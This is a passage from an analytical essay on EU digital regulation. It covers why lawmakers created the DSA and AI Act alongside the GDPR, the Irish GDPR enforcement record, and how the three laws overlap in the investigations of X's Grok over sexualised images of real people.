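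They find support in the history of data protection. The German state of Hesse passed the first such law in 1970, while governments were building computerised databases of their populations. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law but allowed a census with safeguards, such as limits on the use of the data and independent supervision. Parliament passed a revised law, and the census went ahead in 1987.

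Yang and Yan identify three kinds of collective harm from data processing. It gives large companies too much power over people who cannot see how the companies use their data. It sorts people into groups and can entrench disadvantage, as when crime maps raise insurance costs in poor neighbourhoods. It also shapes people's behaviour for profit, which can weaken democratic debate and independent thought. Yang and Yan think data protection is better suited to these problems than privacy, which usually protects individuals from intrusion.

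They are convincing about how the GDPR works. Many of its duties apply even if nobody complains, and better security protects everyone in a database. The Italian ban also covered everyone in Italy, including people who did not know that OpenAI held their data.

Their case that the GDPR is aimed at collective harm is weaker. They cite Article 22, which limits fully automated decisions, but that article gives a right to the individual affected. They also cite Article 37, which requires some organisations that monitor people on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. That shows concern about the number of people affected, but not about elections or public debate.

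One of their examples is also doubtful. They write that Facebook and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica were deeply involved in the Brexit referendum, but the UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica's role had not gone beyond some initial enquiries.

Yang and Yan accept that the GDPR regulates infrastructure only imperfectly, and they want it to rely less on individual control and more on institutional accountability. This is easier to defend as a proposal for reform than as a description of current law. Authorities could partly move in this direction now by asking companies to consider in their DPIAs how small effects add up across millions of people. But even a GDPR that fully covered collective harm would not apply to the model trained on viruses and bacteria, because it would still cover only personal data.

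## Why did the designers of the new laws not leave the task to data protection law?

The European Commission explained its reasons for the AI Act but barely addressed the question for the DSA. In 2021 it wrote that AI can harm people and society without any use of personal data, that data protection law works mainly after the harm, and that it often does not bind the companies that build AI. For the DSA, it pointed to gaps in the law on online content and did not discuss whether the GDPR could fill them. Commentators often also argue that national authorities, above all Ireland's, had enforced the GDPR too slowly. This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on inference.

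The official reasons come mainly from the impact assessments that the Commission publishes with major proposals. Each describes a problem, compares ways of dealing with it and defends the Commission's choice. The assessments are good evidence of the arguments the Commission was willing to make in public, but weaker evidence of its motives, because the officials who want the law also write the assessment. An internal panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, checks the drafts. Its *Impact assessment / Digital Services Act* rated the DSA assessment "positive with reservations". Their forecasts can also be wrong. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, found that the GDPR's impact assessment had significantly underestimated the cost of compliance, particularly for smaller firms.

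### The DSA: a gap in the law on online content

The DSA grew out of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which set the basic rules for online services and limited their liability for what users post. The Commission wanted to update that law, so its 2020 assessment dealt mostly with illegal content, platforms' power over their users and conflicting national rules. The assessment listed data protection, copyright and audiovisual services among the fields in which the EU had legislated since 2000.

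The European Commission described a "regulatory gap" on systemic issues (paragraphs 102 to 108). Each of the newer laws covered one kind of problem, such as copyright infringement or the sale of ingredients for explosives, and often only one kind of service. EU audiovisual law, for example, covered hate speech in videos on video-sharing platforms but not in written posts elsewhere. Voluntary codes bound only the companies that signed them, and no authority could punish a company for ignoring one. Companies applied the Commission's 2018 recommendation selectively. The Commission concluded that "systemic elements remain unaddressed".

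The Commission was looking for gaps in content law and found them. It does not mention the GDPR in that passage, and extending the GDPR was not among the options it compared or discarded. It therefore never argued there that data protection law had failed to control systemic risk.

Elsewhere in the assessment, the Commission warned that systems for amplifying information would increasingly affect individual rights, including data protection, and also "more collective concerns" such as democratic participation and media pluralism. On this view, data protection was one of several interests at stake. When the Commission scored each option's effect on fundamental rights, it expected its preferred option to bring large gains for freedom of expression, non-discrimination and children's rights, but no change in the protection of personal data, so it evidently did not think of the DSA as a data protection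 reform.

The Commission argued for the new duties largely because platforms knew far more than authorities, researchers or users about how their design affected society, and it expected this gap to grow. Risk assessments, outside audits and access to data for researchers were meant to narrow the gap. In the public consultation, 72% of those who answered the relevant question considered both audits and risk assessments essential, especially against disinformation.

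On supervision, the Commission argued that the largest platforms affect the whole EU, while national authorities have limited technical resources. In paragraphs 166 and 167, it therefore proposed a board of national coordinators, help from other countries in complex investigations, and letting the Commission act directly against the largest platforms. It considered both a board with binding powers and a purely advisory one, and the DSA's board is advisory.

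The Commission's figures for this argument concern the E-Commerce Directive, not the GDPR. Under the directive, a country that wants to restrict a service based elsewhere in the EU must normally first ask the service's home country to act. Countries had sent 141 notifications through this system in about two decades, and only 18 concerned online platforms. They complained that replies were slow and often poor. Critics later made a very similar complaint about the GDPR.

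The Commission also considered giving the board's work to an existing body. In paragraph 174 it named six candidates, including the EDPB, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its police agency Europol. It reported that after an initial screening "no appropriate synergies were identified", but gave no reasons for rejecting any of the six.

The EDPB has no investigators of its own to send into a platform, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU institutions, not companies. Neither has any particular expertise in unsafe toys or terrorist videos. The Commission may have had these limits in mind, but that is a guess. The screening also considered only who should bring the national coordinators together, so it offers little evidence about whether data protection law could have handled the risks.

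In paragraph 171, the Commission defended supervision by the country where a company is established, calling it "the optimum model" for effective enforcement. The GDPR's one-stop-shop is based on the same idea, which makes this paragraph the hardest to reconcile with the view that the Commission designed the DSA to avoid another GDPR.

### The AI Act: an explicit judgment on the GDPR

The AI Act's assessment of April 2021 is much more direct. In it, the European Commission argued that AI causes some problems that even a good data protection law does not solve. It called the GDPR "strong and modern" and said it had recently been evaluated as "fit for purpose". It also noted that data protection authorities had already stopped facial recognition in schools in Sweden and France.

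One reason was the Commission's view that AI can violate people's rights even when it processes only anonymous or other non-personal data. The Commission added that mass surveillance, profiling and scoring also affect "society as a whole" and values such as democracy and the rule of law.

The other problems concern how the law works, and they add up. Suppose an employer buys software to rank job applicants, and it marks women down.

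- A rejected applicant probably does not know that software was involved, so she is unlikely to complain. The Commission wrote that data protection, consumer and equality law rely mainly on enforcement after the event and on remedies for individuals.
- An authority that investigates anyway has to find out how the software reached its ranking. No law required the developer or the employer to keep the necessary records.
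- The employer is responsible for the breach, although the developer could have prevented it more easily. The Commission cited Recital 78, under which the GDPR does not directly bind producers.
- By then, hundreds of other employers may have used the same software. The Commission feared that harmful systems would violate rights "at scale" before any authority acted.

It added that the authorities often lacked the staff, expertise and technical tools to supervise AI.

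This somewhat understates the GDPR, which requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing starts. But the employer in the example, not the developer, would have to write it. The argument about who has the duties is therefore stronger than the one about timing.

The assessment does not support the idea that slow cross-border enforcement was the reason for a new law. The Commission complained that authorities lacked tools for joint investigations with other countries, but in a footnote it exempted data protection authorities from this complaint because they can already cooperate under the GDPR.

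The 2021 assessment also cannot explain the rules on systemic risk, because the proposal contained no such rules. In the *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the European Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk applications, which it estimated at 5% to 15% of the total, and voluntary codes for the rest. National authorities would handle supervision, which would require between one and 25 full-time staff per country.

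### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission had tied the strictest duties to a system's intended purpose, such as choosing job applicants or controlling a machine, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Parliament and the Council had to deal with this during the negotiations, and the Commission published no new impact assessment for the rules they added.

- **6 December 2022:** The Council adopted its position. Providers of general-purpose AI would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers could use it for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week earlier, so the Council had drafted this text before the public took much notice of such models.
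- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopted separate duties for "foundation models", the term it used for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.
- **November 2023:** France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead.
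- **December 2023:** The negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models, extra duties for those with systemic risk, and enforcement by the Commission.

Parliament's list is the best evidence of what the new rules were for. It included harms to the environment and democracy that no data protection authority could pursue as such, and it did not depend on whether a model's training data included personal data. But it is only a list of protected interests, with no argument against relying on the GDPR.

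Italy banned OpenAI in March 2023, while Parliament was still working on its text. Lawmakers could therefore see that the GDPR gave authorities real power over a chatbot, but they still added new duties.

### The one-stop-shop's record in Ireland

By 2021 the GDPR had a reputation for strict rules and slow enforcement against the largest technology companies. The one-stop-shop had put the Irish authority in charge of most of the important cases.

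According to Suzanne Vergnolle in Verfassungsblog's *Enforcement of the DSA and the DMA* (2021), data protection authorities across Europe had imposed at least 760 fines, worth more than €1 billion, by late August 2021. Ireland had imposed fewer than ten and had a backlog of at least 28 cases against big technology firms. Only two such cases had ended in a decision and a fine.

These counts are crude. Fining a local shop for a badly placed camera takes far less work than investigating a global messaging service, and a pending case may be a month or three years old. The WhatsApp case gives a better idea of where the time went:

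| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Ireland opens an investigation into what WhatsApp tells people about its use of their data |
| December 2020 | Ireland sends the other authorities a draft decision, and they cannot agree on it |
| 28 July 2021 | The EDPB settles the dispute and gives Ireland one month to adopt a final decision |
| 2 September 2021 | Ireland adopts the decision and fines WhatsApp €225 million |

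The case took almost 33 months. About 24 of them passed before the other authorities received a draft, so the Irish investigation caused more of the delay than the disagreement that followed.

Meanwhile WhatsApp had changed its terms again. Hamburg's authority used an emergency procedure to ban Facebook from processing WhatsApp users' data, and asked the EDPB to extend the ban to the whole EU. The EDPB found no urgency and told Ireland to investigate, without setting a deadline. As Verfassungsblog notes, if a decision takes years, it may no longer address what the company is doing.

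Luxembourg's data protection authority was slow too, taking more than three years to decide a case against Amazon, which has its European headquarters there. Critics also blamed governments for giving the authorities too little money and too few technical experts. The GDPR made this worse by putting the authority where a company has its European headquarters in charge of cross-border cases. This concentrated the hardest cases in Ireland, whose authority also had to oversee every Irish hospital, school and shop.

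Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. The EDPB had to instruct it to fine Meta. These cases show that the one-stop-shop can produce severe penalties, but they came too late to influence the DSA.

### How the Council moved systemic risk to the Commission

The Commission's draft of December 2020 kept a leading role for the coordinator in a platform's home country and set deadlines to prevent delay. If another country's coordinator complained, the home coordinator had two months to respond. The matter could then go to the Commission for up to three months, and back to the home coordinator for another two. A complaint would therefore lead to action within seven months. The Commission could also step in itself against the largest platforms, but only after what Jaursch (2021), in *The DSA Draft*, called "a long, multi-step process".

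Governments disagreed about this arrangement. *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act* (Buri and van Hoboken, 2021) describes how France and other large countries wanted national authorities to have powers over platforms that serve their citizens from elsewhere in the EU. Ten countries led by Ireland defended home-country supervision. Around October 2021, a group led by France began instead to support having the Commission alone supervise the largest platforms.

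The Council adopted this solution on 25 November 2021 for the systemic-risk duties and the related rules on transparency and access to data. For the largest platforms' other duties, the Commission would share responsibility with each platform's home country. A summary of the Council's position on the Dutch Senate's website presents the change as a matter of "effective enforcement".

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) contains seven statements in which eight governments explained their positions. None of the governments mentioned the GDPR. Germany welcomed the Commission's stronger powers because they would ensure effective enforcement. Luxembourg thought it counterproductive for 27 authorities to apply the rules to the same case, and pointed out that the Commission would have similar powers under the Digital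 Markets Act, a competition-related law then under negotiation. Hungary and Poland wanted a larger role for the countries where a platform's users live.

Outside observers draw the link to the GDPR. Buri and van Hoboken wrote that the approach "appears informed by" poor experience with GDPR enforcement and the "stalemate" at the Irish authority. Jaursch wrote that the Commission's earlier draft "seems intent on learning" from the same problems. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties was more categorical, writing in The Irish Times' *Ireland blew its chance to be super enforcer for online content* that the EU "clearly regards Ireland as having failed".

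The timing supports them, since the Council changed the text less than three months after the WhatsApp decision. But the change also makes sense as a bargain. France got a supervisor outside the platforms' home countries, and the group around Ireland kept the home-country rule for all other services. The GDPR's record probably made the bargain easier to reach, but we can't tell how much it mattered from what the governments wrote.

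### Three kinds of reason

The arguments for separate laws concern what the law protects, which duties it imposes and who enforces it. The table separates what the lawmakers wrote from what commentators added.

| Reason | What lawmakers wrote | What commentators add |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | AI can harm society without personal data; platforms affect democratic participation as well as data protection | Ryan replies that the GDPR already prohibited some of the practices the DSA targets |
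| Which duties it imposes | Data protection law acts mostly after the event and often misses AI developers; content law left platforms' systemic problems unaddressed | Not a major theme |
| Who enforces it | The largest platforms operate across the EU, and national authorities have limited technical resources | The one-stop-shop had failed against large technology companies |

### Was the GDPR too narrow?

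The strongest reason is that some of the risks do not depend on information about people. A dangerous AI model may use no personal data, and the unsafe chargers sold on Temu would be just as unsafe if the platform held no data about its customers.

Lawmakers could not easily have widened the GDPR instead. Its legal basis, Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, allows the EU to make rules on the processing of personal data, so duties about toys or biological weapons would have needed a different basis. Parliament and the Council would also have had to reopen a law that had taken them more than four years to negotiate. The Commission may well have wanted to avoid that, though it did not give this as a reason.

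The argument is much weaker for problems that do arise from personal data. Ryan points out that misleading consent requests and advertising based on intimate profiles were already unlawful under the GDPR, yet lawmakers "felt the need to outlaw these things again". If he is right, the EU already had a rule against these practices but lacked an authority that would apply it.

### Did the new duties have to be in new laws?

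For platforms, it is not obvious that a new law was needed. A social network must already carry out a DPIA on the profiling behind its feed. The EDPB (2025) has since written that GDPR duties such as collecting less data may help to address systemic risks, and that a DPIA is likely to be mandatory where a platform finds such risks. Parliament and the Council could have made the largest companies publish their DPIAs, submit them to outside auditors and consider how small effects on individuals add up. That would have answered much of the Commission's complaint about unequal knowledge, at least for feeds and advertising.

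Data protection law would not have covered a platform's other decisions, such as how many moderators to employ for Estonian posts. Combining the DSA's risk assessment with the one required by data protection law would also have saved little money. The Commission estimated that a platform would spend €40,000 to €86,000 a year on the DSA's risk assessments and €55,000 to €545,000 on audits, not counting any measures to reduce the risks. These are small sums for companies of this size.

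The case for new duties is stronger for AI, because the GDPR often does not bind the developer of a model that others use. Lawmakers could have amended the GDPR to bind developers directly, which would have helped with models that leak personal data. But developers would still have had no duty to test whether their models can help someone attack a power grid.

### Does slow enforcement explain the choice?

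Ireland's delays in enforcing the GDPR are a good reason to change who enforces it, but on their own they are a poor reason to write a different law. If delay had been the only problem, the EU could have created a central GDPR enforcer and made it responsible for the largest companies.

The record also does not explain why enforcement went to the Commission. Jaursch drew the same lesson from the GDPR but recommended a new, specialised EU agency, because the Commission is a political body. Buri and van Hoboken also thought an independent EU regulator would be more appropriate. The GDPR's experience supports central enforcement, which could have taken several forms.

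Central enforcement seems to have helped somewhat so far. The Commission took almost 24 months to fine X and 28 to fine AliExpress, compared with almost 33 for Ireland's WhatsApp case. But three cases under two laws are weak evidence, and parts of the X investigation have now lasted longer than the whole WhatsApp case.

Ryan raised a more basic objection in spring 2022, days after negotiators had agreed on the DSA. The Commission was supposed to make sure that member states applied the GDPR, but in his view it had failed to act against Ireland. He questioned why anyone should expect it to do better as the supervisor itself.

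The comparison is not quite fair, because the Commission can act against the company itself under the DSA, while under the GDPR it can only take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law. The Irish authority is independent, and proving that it works too slowly is harder than proving that a government has missed a deadline.

Still, the objection has some force, because nothing prevented the Commission from pressing Ireland harder or publishing better figures on its progress. The Commission did not agree to ask national authorities for an overview of their large cross-border cases every two months until Ryan's organisation had complained to the European Ombudsman. A new law gave the Commission stronger powers but did not guarantee that it would use them. Ryan also reported that Parliament wanted the same approach for the AI Act, and this happened for general-purpose models in December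 2023.

### What did the data protection bodies ask for?

The data protection bodies did not argue that the GDPR was enough. In February 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021) published an opinion on the draft DSA. It advised that recommender systems should not use profiling by default, and that the DSA should give authorities an explicit legal basis to cooperate and exchange information. The EDPS assumed that data protection authorities would share oversight with other authorities, each acting within its own area.

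In a joint opinion of June 2021 on the planned AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked the EU to make data protection authorities the national supervisors of AI. These authorities already applied the GDPR to AI that uses personal data, so giving them this role would provide companies with a single contact and make it easier to apply the two laws consistently. The two bodies also wanted the planned European board for AI to be more independent, and objected to the Commission's dominant role in it.

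The authorities best placed to say whether the GDPR already covered "societal risks for groups of individuals" thought the AI Act should cover them expressly. They asked lawmakers to go further than the GDPR does and require companies to assess and reduce these risks as well.

Data protection authorities wanted a larger role, but the Commission's own analysis had found that authorities lacked the staff and expertise to supervise AI, and data protection authorities already had more cases than they could handle. They would also have had to learn product safety, since the proposal covered AI in machinery and medical devices. But any other authority would also have needed new staff, and most had no experience with fundamental rights.

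The final Act gives data protection authorities part of what they wanted. Member states can choose their own supervisors for most systems, but they must normally assign supervision of high-risk systems for law enforcement, border control and justice to data protection authorities or to bodies with similar independence. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The joint opinion did not address who should supervise these models, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for them.

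### The 2025 regulation on GDPR procedure

The EU has since tried to speed up the GDPR itself. The Commission proposed new procedural rules in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted them in November 2025 as Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. The regulation applies to cross-border cases and changes several steps:

- All authorities use the same criteria to decide whether a complaint is admissible.
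- The lead authority must tell the others early on what it considers the main issues, so that they can object before it has finished a draft.
- The lead authority normally has 15 months to investigate, and up to 12 more if the case is especially complex.
- Simple cases follow a shorter procedure with a limit of 12 months.
- Companies and complainants have clearer rights to see the preliminary findings and respond to them.

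The WhatsApp case shows how much this might achieve. Ireland's authority investigated for about 24 months before it sent out a draft. That would exceed the normal limit but not the 27 months allowed for complex cases, and an authority could easily call a case of that size complex. The early exchange of views might have saved more time, because the authorities spent another eight months on disagreements they discovered only after seeing the draft.

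The regulation keeps the one-stop-shop and gives the authorities no additional staff. A deadline helps when an authority neglects a case, but much less when it lacks the staff to finish it. The new rules apply only from April 2027, so the Irish authority could open a complex case in their first month and still be investigating it in the summer of 2029 without missing the deadline.

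## What happens when all three laws apply to the same service?

The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act apply side by side, so a company that complies with one can still break another. The chatbot Grok is a good test case. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used it to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA, and Ireland's data protection authority opened one under the GDPR. The AI Act imposes duties on xAI, which develops Grok and belongs to the same group as X. By early December 2026, neither authority had announced a decision about the images.

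### Why the GDPR still applies

Article 2(4)(g) of the DSA leaves EU data protection law intact, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out. Article 2(7) of the AI Act does the same, with narrow exceptions for testing AI for bias and for trials of new AI under an authority's supervision.

A duty under the DSA does not give a platform general permission to use personal data. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) stresses that each use still needs a legal ground under the GDPR and must involve no more data than necessary. Sometimes the DSA duty provides that ground, because the GDPR allows processing that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept this for the duty to protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA, if the platform can show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. For example, a platform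 could rely on Article 28 to check whether a user is an adult, but not to sell the result to advertisers.

The DSA and the GDPR also have equal rank, so when they conflict, a court has to look for a reading that respects both.

### Where the newer laws build on data protection law

The DSA uses several of the GDPR's concepts and adds stricter rules. Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR allows a company to use such data with a person's explicit consent, but the DSA's ban has no exception for consent. Article 28(2) bans all advertising based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

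Article 34 requires the largest platforms to consider fundamental rights, including privacy and the protection of personal data, when they assess systemic risks. A practice that violates many users' data protection rights can therefore also be a systemic risk.

Recommender systems fall under both laws too. Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. The EDPB adds that they should present both kinds of feed equally, should not nudge users towards the profiled one, and should stop collecting data for profiling while a user has that feed switched off. Otherwise, a platform could show a neutral feed and still build a profile in the background.

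The EDPB also thinks that a feed's choice of content may count as an automated "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR if it can have serious consequences for someone. That article restricts fully automated decisions and, where it allows them, usually gives people a right to human review. It is hard to see how a platform could offer that review for every post in a feed. Companies and business associations sent 18 of the 33 replies to the EDPB (2026) consultation, and Article 22 was one of their main concerns.

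Recital 118 of the AI Act deals with AI models built into a very large platform or search engine. Because the DSA's risk-management rules already apply to such a service, the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

This is meant to save companies from assessing the same risk twice, but the platform and the model's developer may be different companies. A platform's DSA assessment would also rarely examine whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. And since a recital cannot create an exemption by itself, a developer would be unwise to rely on it instead of complying with Article 55.

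### The DSA investigation of Grok

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok's users created and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this number from a sample, so it is an estimate rather than a minimum.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it wants to know whether X:

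- properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being;
- carried out a separate risk assessment before it launched functions with a critical impact on those risks, and sent the Commission the report.

The Commission also extended its older investigation of X's recommender system to cover X's planned switch to a Grok-based one. *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) reports that the Commission can impose interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes. Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping with the investigation.

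The evidence against X's assessments looks strong. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a low risk. The Commission fined Temu for relying on general information about its industry, and an assessment that leaves out a major function would be even harder to defend.

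Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system" that Article 34 requires X to assess. X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle's argument is strongest for the Grok account that posts its images publicly on X, and weaker for images that someone makes in a separate Grok app and never shares on X. A decision on this point would also help clarify how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers now that the Commission has designated it as a very large search engine.

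### The Irish data protection inquiries

X's main EU establishment is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads GDPR cases against it and has two open inquiries into Grok.

In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened the older inquiry, to examine whether X could lawfully use personal data in European users' public posts to train Grok's models and whether it had told people enough about this.

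The other inquiry, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 17 February 2026, concerns the sexualised images. It examines X's Irish company under four articles of the GDPR, which cover the basic principles of data processing, its legal ground, data protection by design, and data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a fake nude image made from it.

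Under both the GDPR and the DSA, it therefore matters whether X examined the danger before it launched the function. A DPIA would focus on the person in the photo, who never agreed to this use of it. The DSA assessment would also cover the effect on women and children across the EU, such as whether fear of these images drives women off the platform.

The GDPR gives victims who do not use X more rights than the DSA does. They can complain to an authority, claim damages and demand that X erase an image. The DSA lets anyone report illegal content, but only users of the service can claim compensation under its Article 54.

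The Irish authority can also act informally. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training AI on information that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, and X confirmed a pause, according to a POLITICO report summarised in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages. It had told them that such training breaks the GDPR, partly because people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026)). Its talks with the companies stopped some uses of data before they began, whereas its inquiry into training on public posts has lasted almost 20 months.

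### What the AI Act requires of xAI

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. That chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk, so xAI presumably has at least one and must meet the extra duties in Article 55.

These duties fit the image scandal less well than the DSA does, because much weaker models can also produce fake nudes, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models. If xAI makes the images with a separate, smaller model, that model may not be in the stricter tier.

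The AI Act could still affect how xAI manages risk. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Code requires signatories to give risk management adequate resources, and it would be difficult to argue that a team that small meets this requirement.

The AI Office has not announced any step against xAI. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office's publicly known questions about safety incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

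A new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which lawmakers added to the AI Act, fits the case better. The EU began to apply it in early December 2026, so it cannot cover the images from last winter, but it would cover new ones. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones against X. But the ban has the advantage that the AI Office would not have to show that a company's risk assessment was inadequate.

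| Law and subject | Authority | Main question | Maximum fine (share of worldwide annual turnover) | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: Grok on X | Commission, with Coimisiún na Meán | Did X assess and reduce the risks? | 6% | Open since January 2026 |
| GDPR: sexualised images | Irish Data Protection Commission | Was the processing lawful, and did X design and assess it properly? | 4% | Open since February 2026 |
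| GDPR: training on public posts | Irish Data Protection Commission | Could X lawfully use the posts? | 4% | Open since April 2025 |
| AI Act: model with systemic risk | Commission, through the AI Office | Does xAI assess and reduce systemic risks? | 3%, or €15 million if higher | No public case against xAI |
| AI Act: nudification ban | Commission, through the AI Office | Does Grok still produce such images? | 7%, or €35 million if higher | Applies since early December 2026 |

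The maximum GDPR fine is 4% for breaching the basic principles or lacking a legal ground, and 2% for poor design or a missing DPIA.

Fines may matter less than orders to change the service. The Irish authority can ban X from processing people's photos with Grok, and the AI Office can make xAI restrict or withdraw a model. Neither has announced such a step. Outside the EU, Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*.

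### Must the authorities consult each other?

The main precedent is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21), which the Court of Justice decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had barred Facebook from combining its users' data with data from other websites and apps without their consent. It reasoned that Facebook was abusing its market power, partly because the practice broke the GDPR. Meta objected that only a data protection authority could rule on GDPR breaches.

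The Court allowed a competition authority to consider the GDPR if it needs to do so for its own case. But EU law requires public authorities to cooperate sincerely, so it must follow certain steps:

1. It checks whether a data protection authority or a court has already decided on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that decision on the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
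2. If it is unsure what the decision means, or if a data protection authority is still investigating, it must consult that authority.
3. If the data protection authority does not object or reply within a reasonable time, it can continue.

Suppose the Commission wants to find that X ignored a systemic risk to data protection because Grok used people's photos illegally. The Irish authority is still investigating whether that use was illegal, so the Commission should consult it before taking a position on the GDPR. The Commission could avoid the issue by basing its decision on illegal content and gender-based violence instead.

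The judgment concerned a national competition authority, but the duty of sincere cooperation also binds EU institutions such as the Commission. The Commission has already consulted the EDPB in a case under the Digital Markets Act. On 16 April 2026, it asked how Google's parent company, Alphabet, should anonymise search data before sharing it with rival search engines. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent detailed comments less than three weeks later and cautioned that the planned measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases.

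In announcing the Grok investigation, the Commission mentioned working closely with Coimisiún na Meán but not with the Irish data protection authority, though the Commission and that authority may have talked in private. Authorities often need a legal basis to exchange confidential files, which is a practical obstacle to cooperation. The EDPB has called for such a basis, according to *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from AZOP, Croatia's data protection authority. Meanwhile, the EDPB offers regulators a model agreement, the *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*.

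### Can two authorities fine X for the same images?

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence. It also applies to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal, and fines under these three laws probably are severe enough.

In the *bpost* case of 2022, the Court of Justice explained how this works when two authorities enforce different laws. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority then fined it about €37 million. The Court held that an offence is the same if the facts are identical, even if the laws protect different interests. A second fine can still be lawful if:

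- the laws pursue different legitimate aims;
- clear rules let the company foresee that both could apply;
- the authorities coordinate their cases and conduct them close together in time;
- the total punishment is proportionate to the seriousness of the offence.

The protection starts only once the first decision is final, so the Commission and the Irish authority can investigate X at the same time. It also depends on whether both decisions punish the same legal person. The Irish inquiry concerns X's Irish company, while the AI Act's duties apply to xAI. But in its first DSA fine against X, the Commission treated several companies and Elon Musk as a single entity, which could make the overlap larger.

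How far the facts overlap depends on what each authority punishes. Leaving Grok out of the DSA assessment and failing to carry out a DPIA are different omissions. But if both authorities fine X for failing to stop the same images, the facts are nearly identical, and the second authority would have to take the first fine into account.

A group with a turnover of €3 billion could be fined up to €180 million under the DSA, €120 million under the GDPR and €90 million under the AI Act's rules for model providers. Together that is €390 million, or 13% of turnover. None of the three laws sets a combined limit, so proportionality is the main restraint on the total.

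### Guidelines on how the laws fit together

The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR on 17 September 2026, a year after the draft. The guidelines show how data protection authorities will interpret the two laws, including in everyday moderation. Platforms may rely on legitimate interests when they voluntarily search for illegal content, and they should not require people who report such content to identify themselves unless strictly necessary. Someone who reports a Grok image of a classmate could therefore usually stay anonymous.

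Guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR have taken longer. The EDPB is writing them with the Commission's AI Office (EDPB, *109th Plenary meeting*). In March 2026 the Commission said it would not wait for lawmakers to finish amending the two laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). That summer, the privacy association IAPP expected a draft soon and thought a final version was possible by the end of the year.

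That timetable was optimistic. The Commission and the EDPB published similar draft guidelines on the Digital Markets Act in October 2025 and had not finalised them by May 2026. Companies such as xAI still have no joint official guidance on, for example, how far one risk assessment can meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the GDPR.

### Researchers' access and data minimisation

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to platform data, while the GDPR requires companies to share no more personal data than necessary. Suppose a university team wants to know how many of the people in Grok's images were minors. It may need the images, the users' instructions and the dates, but the people shown have a strong interest in having as few strangers as possible see the images.

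The team could work in a secure environment run by the platform, receive the instructions without usernames, and take away only totals. For suspected child abuse images, criminal law also restricts access, so the team might have to rely on counts made by an authorised organisation.

Privacy is therefore much more often a reason to set conditions on access than a reason to refuse it. Platforms can also ask to change a vetted researcher's request only on narrow grounds under the DSA, which limits a company's ability to hide its own failures by citing its users' privacy.

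Deletion is harder to reconcile with research. Victims can demand that X erase their images, and X should do so quickly, but researchers then cannot check how many images there were. Keeping a record of each removal, but not the image itself, would solve much of this problem.

### Age checks and privacy

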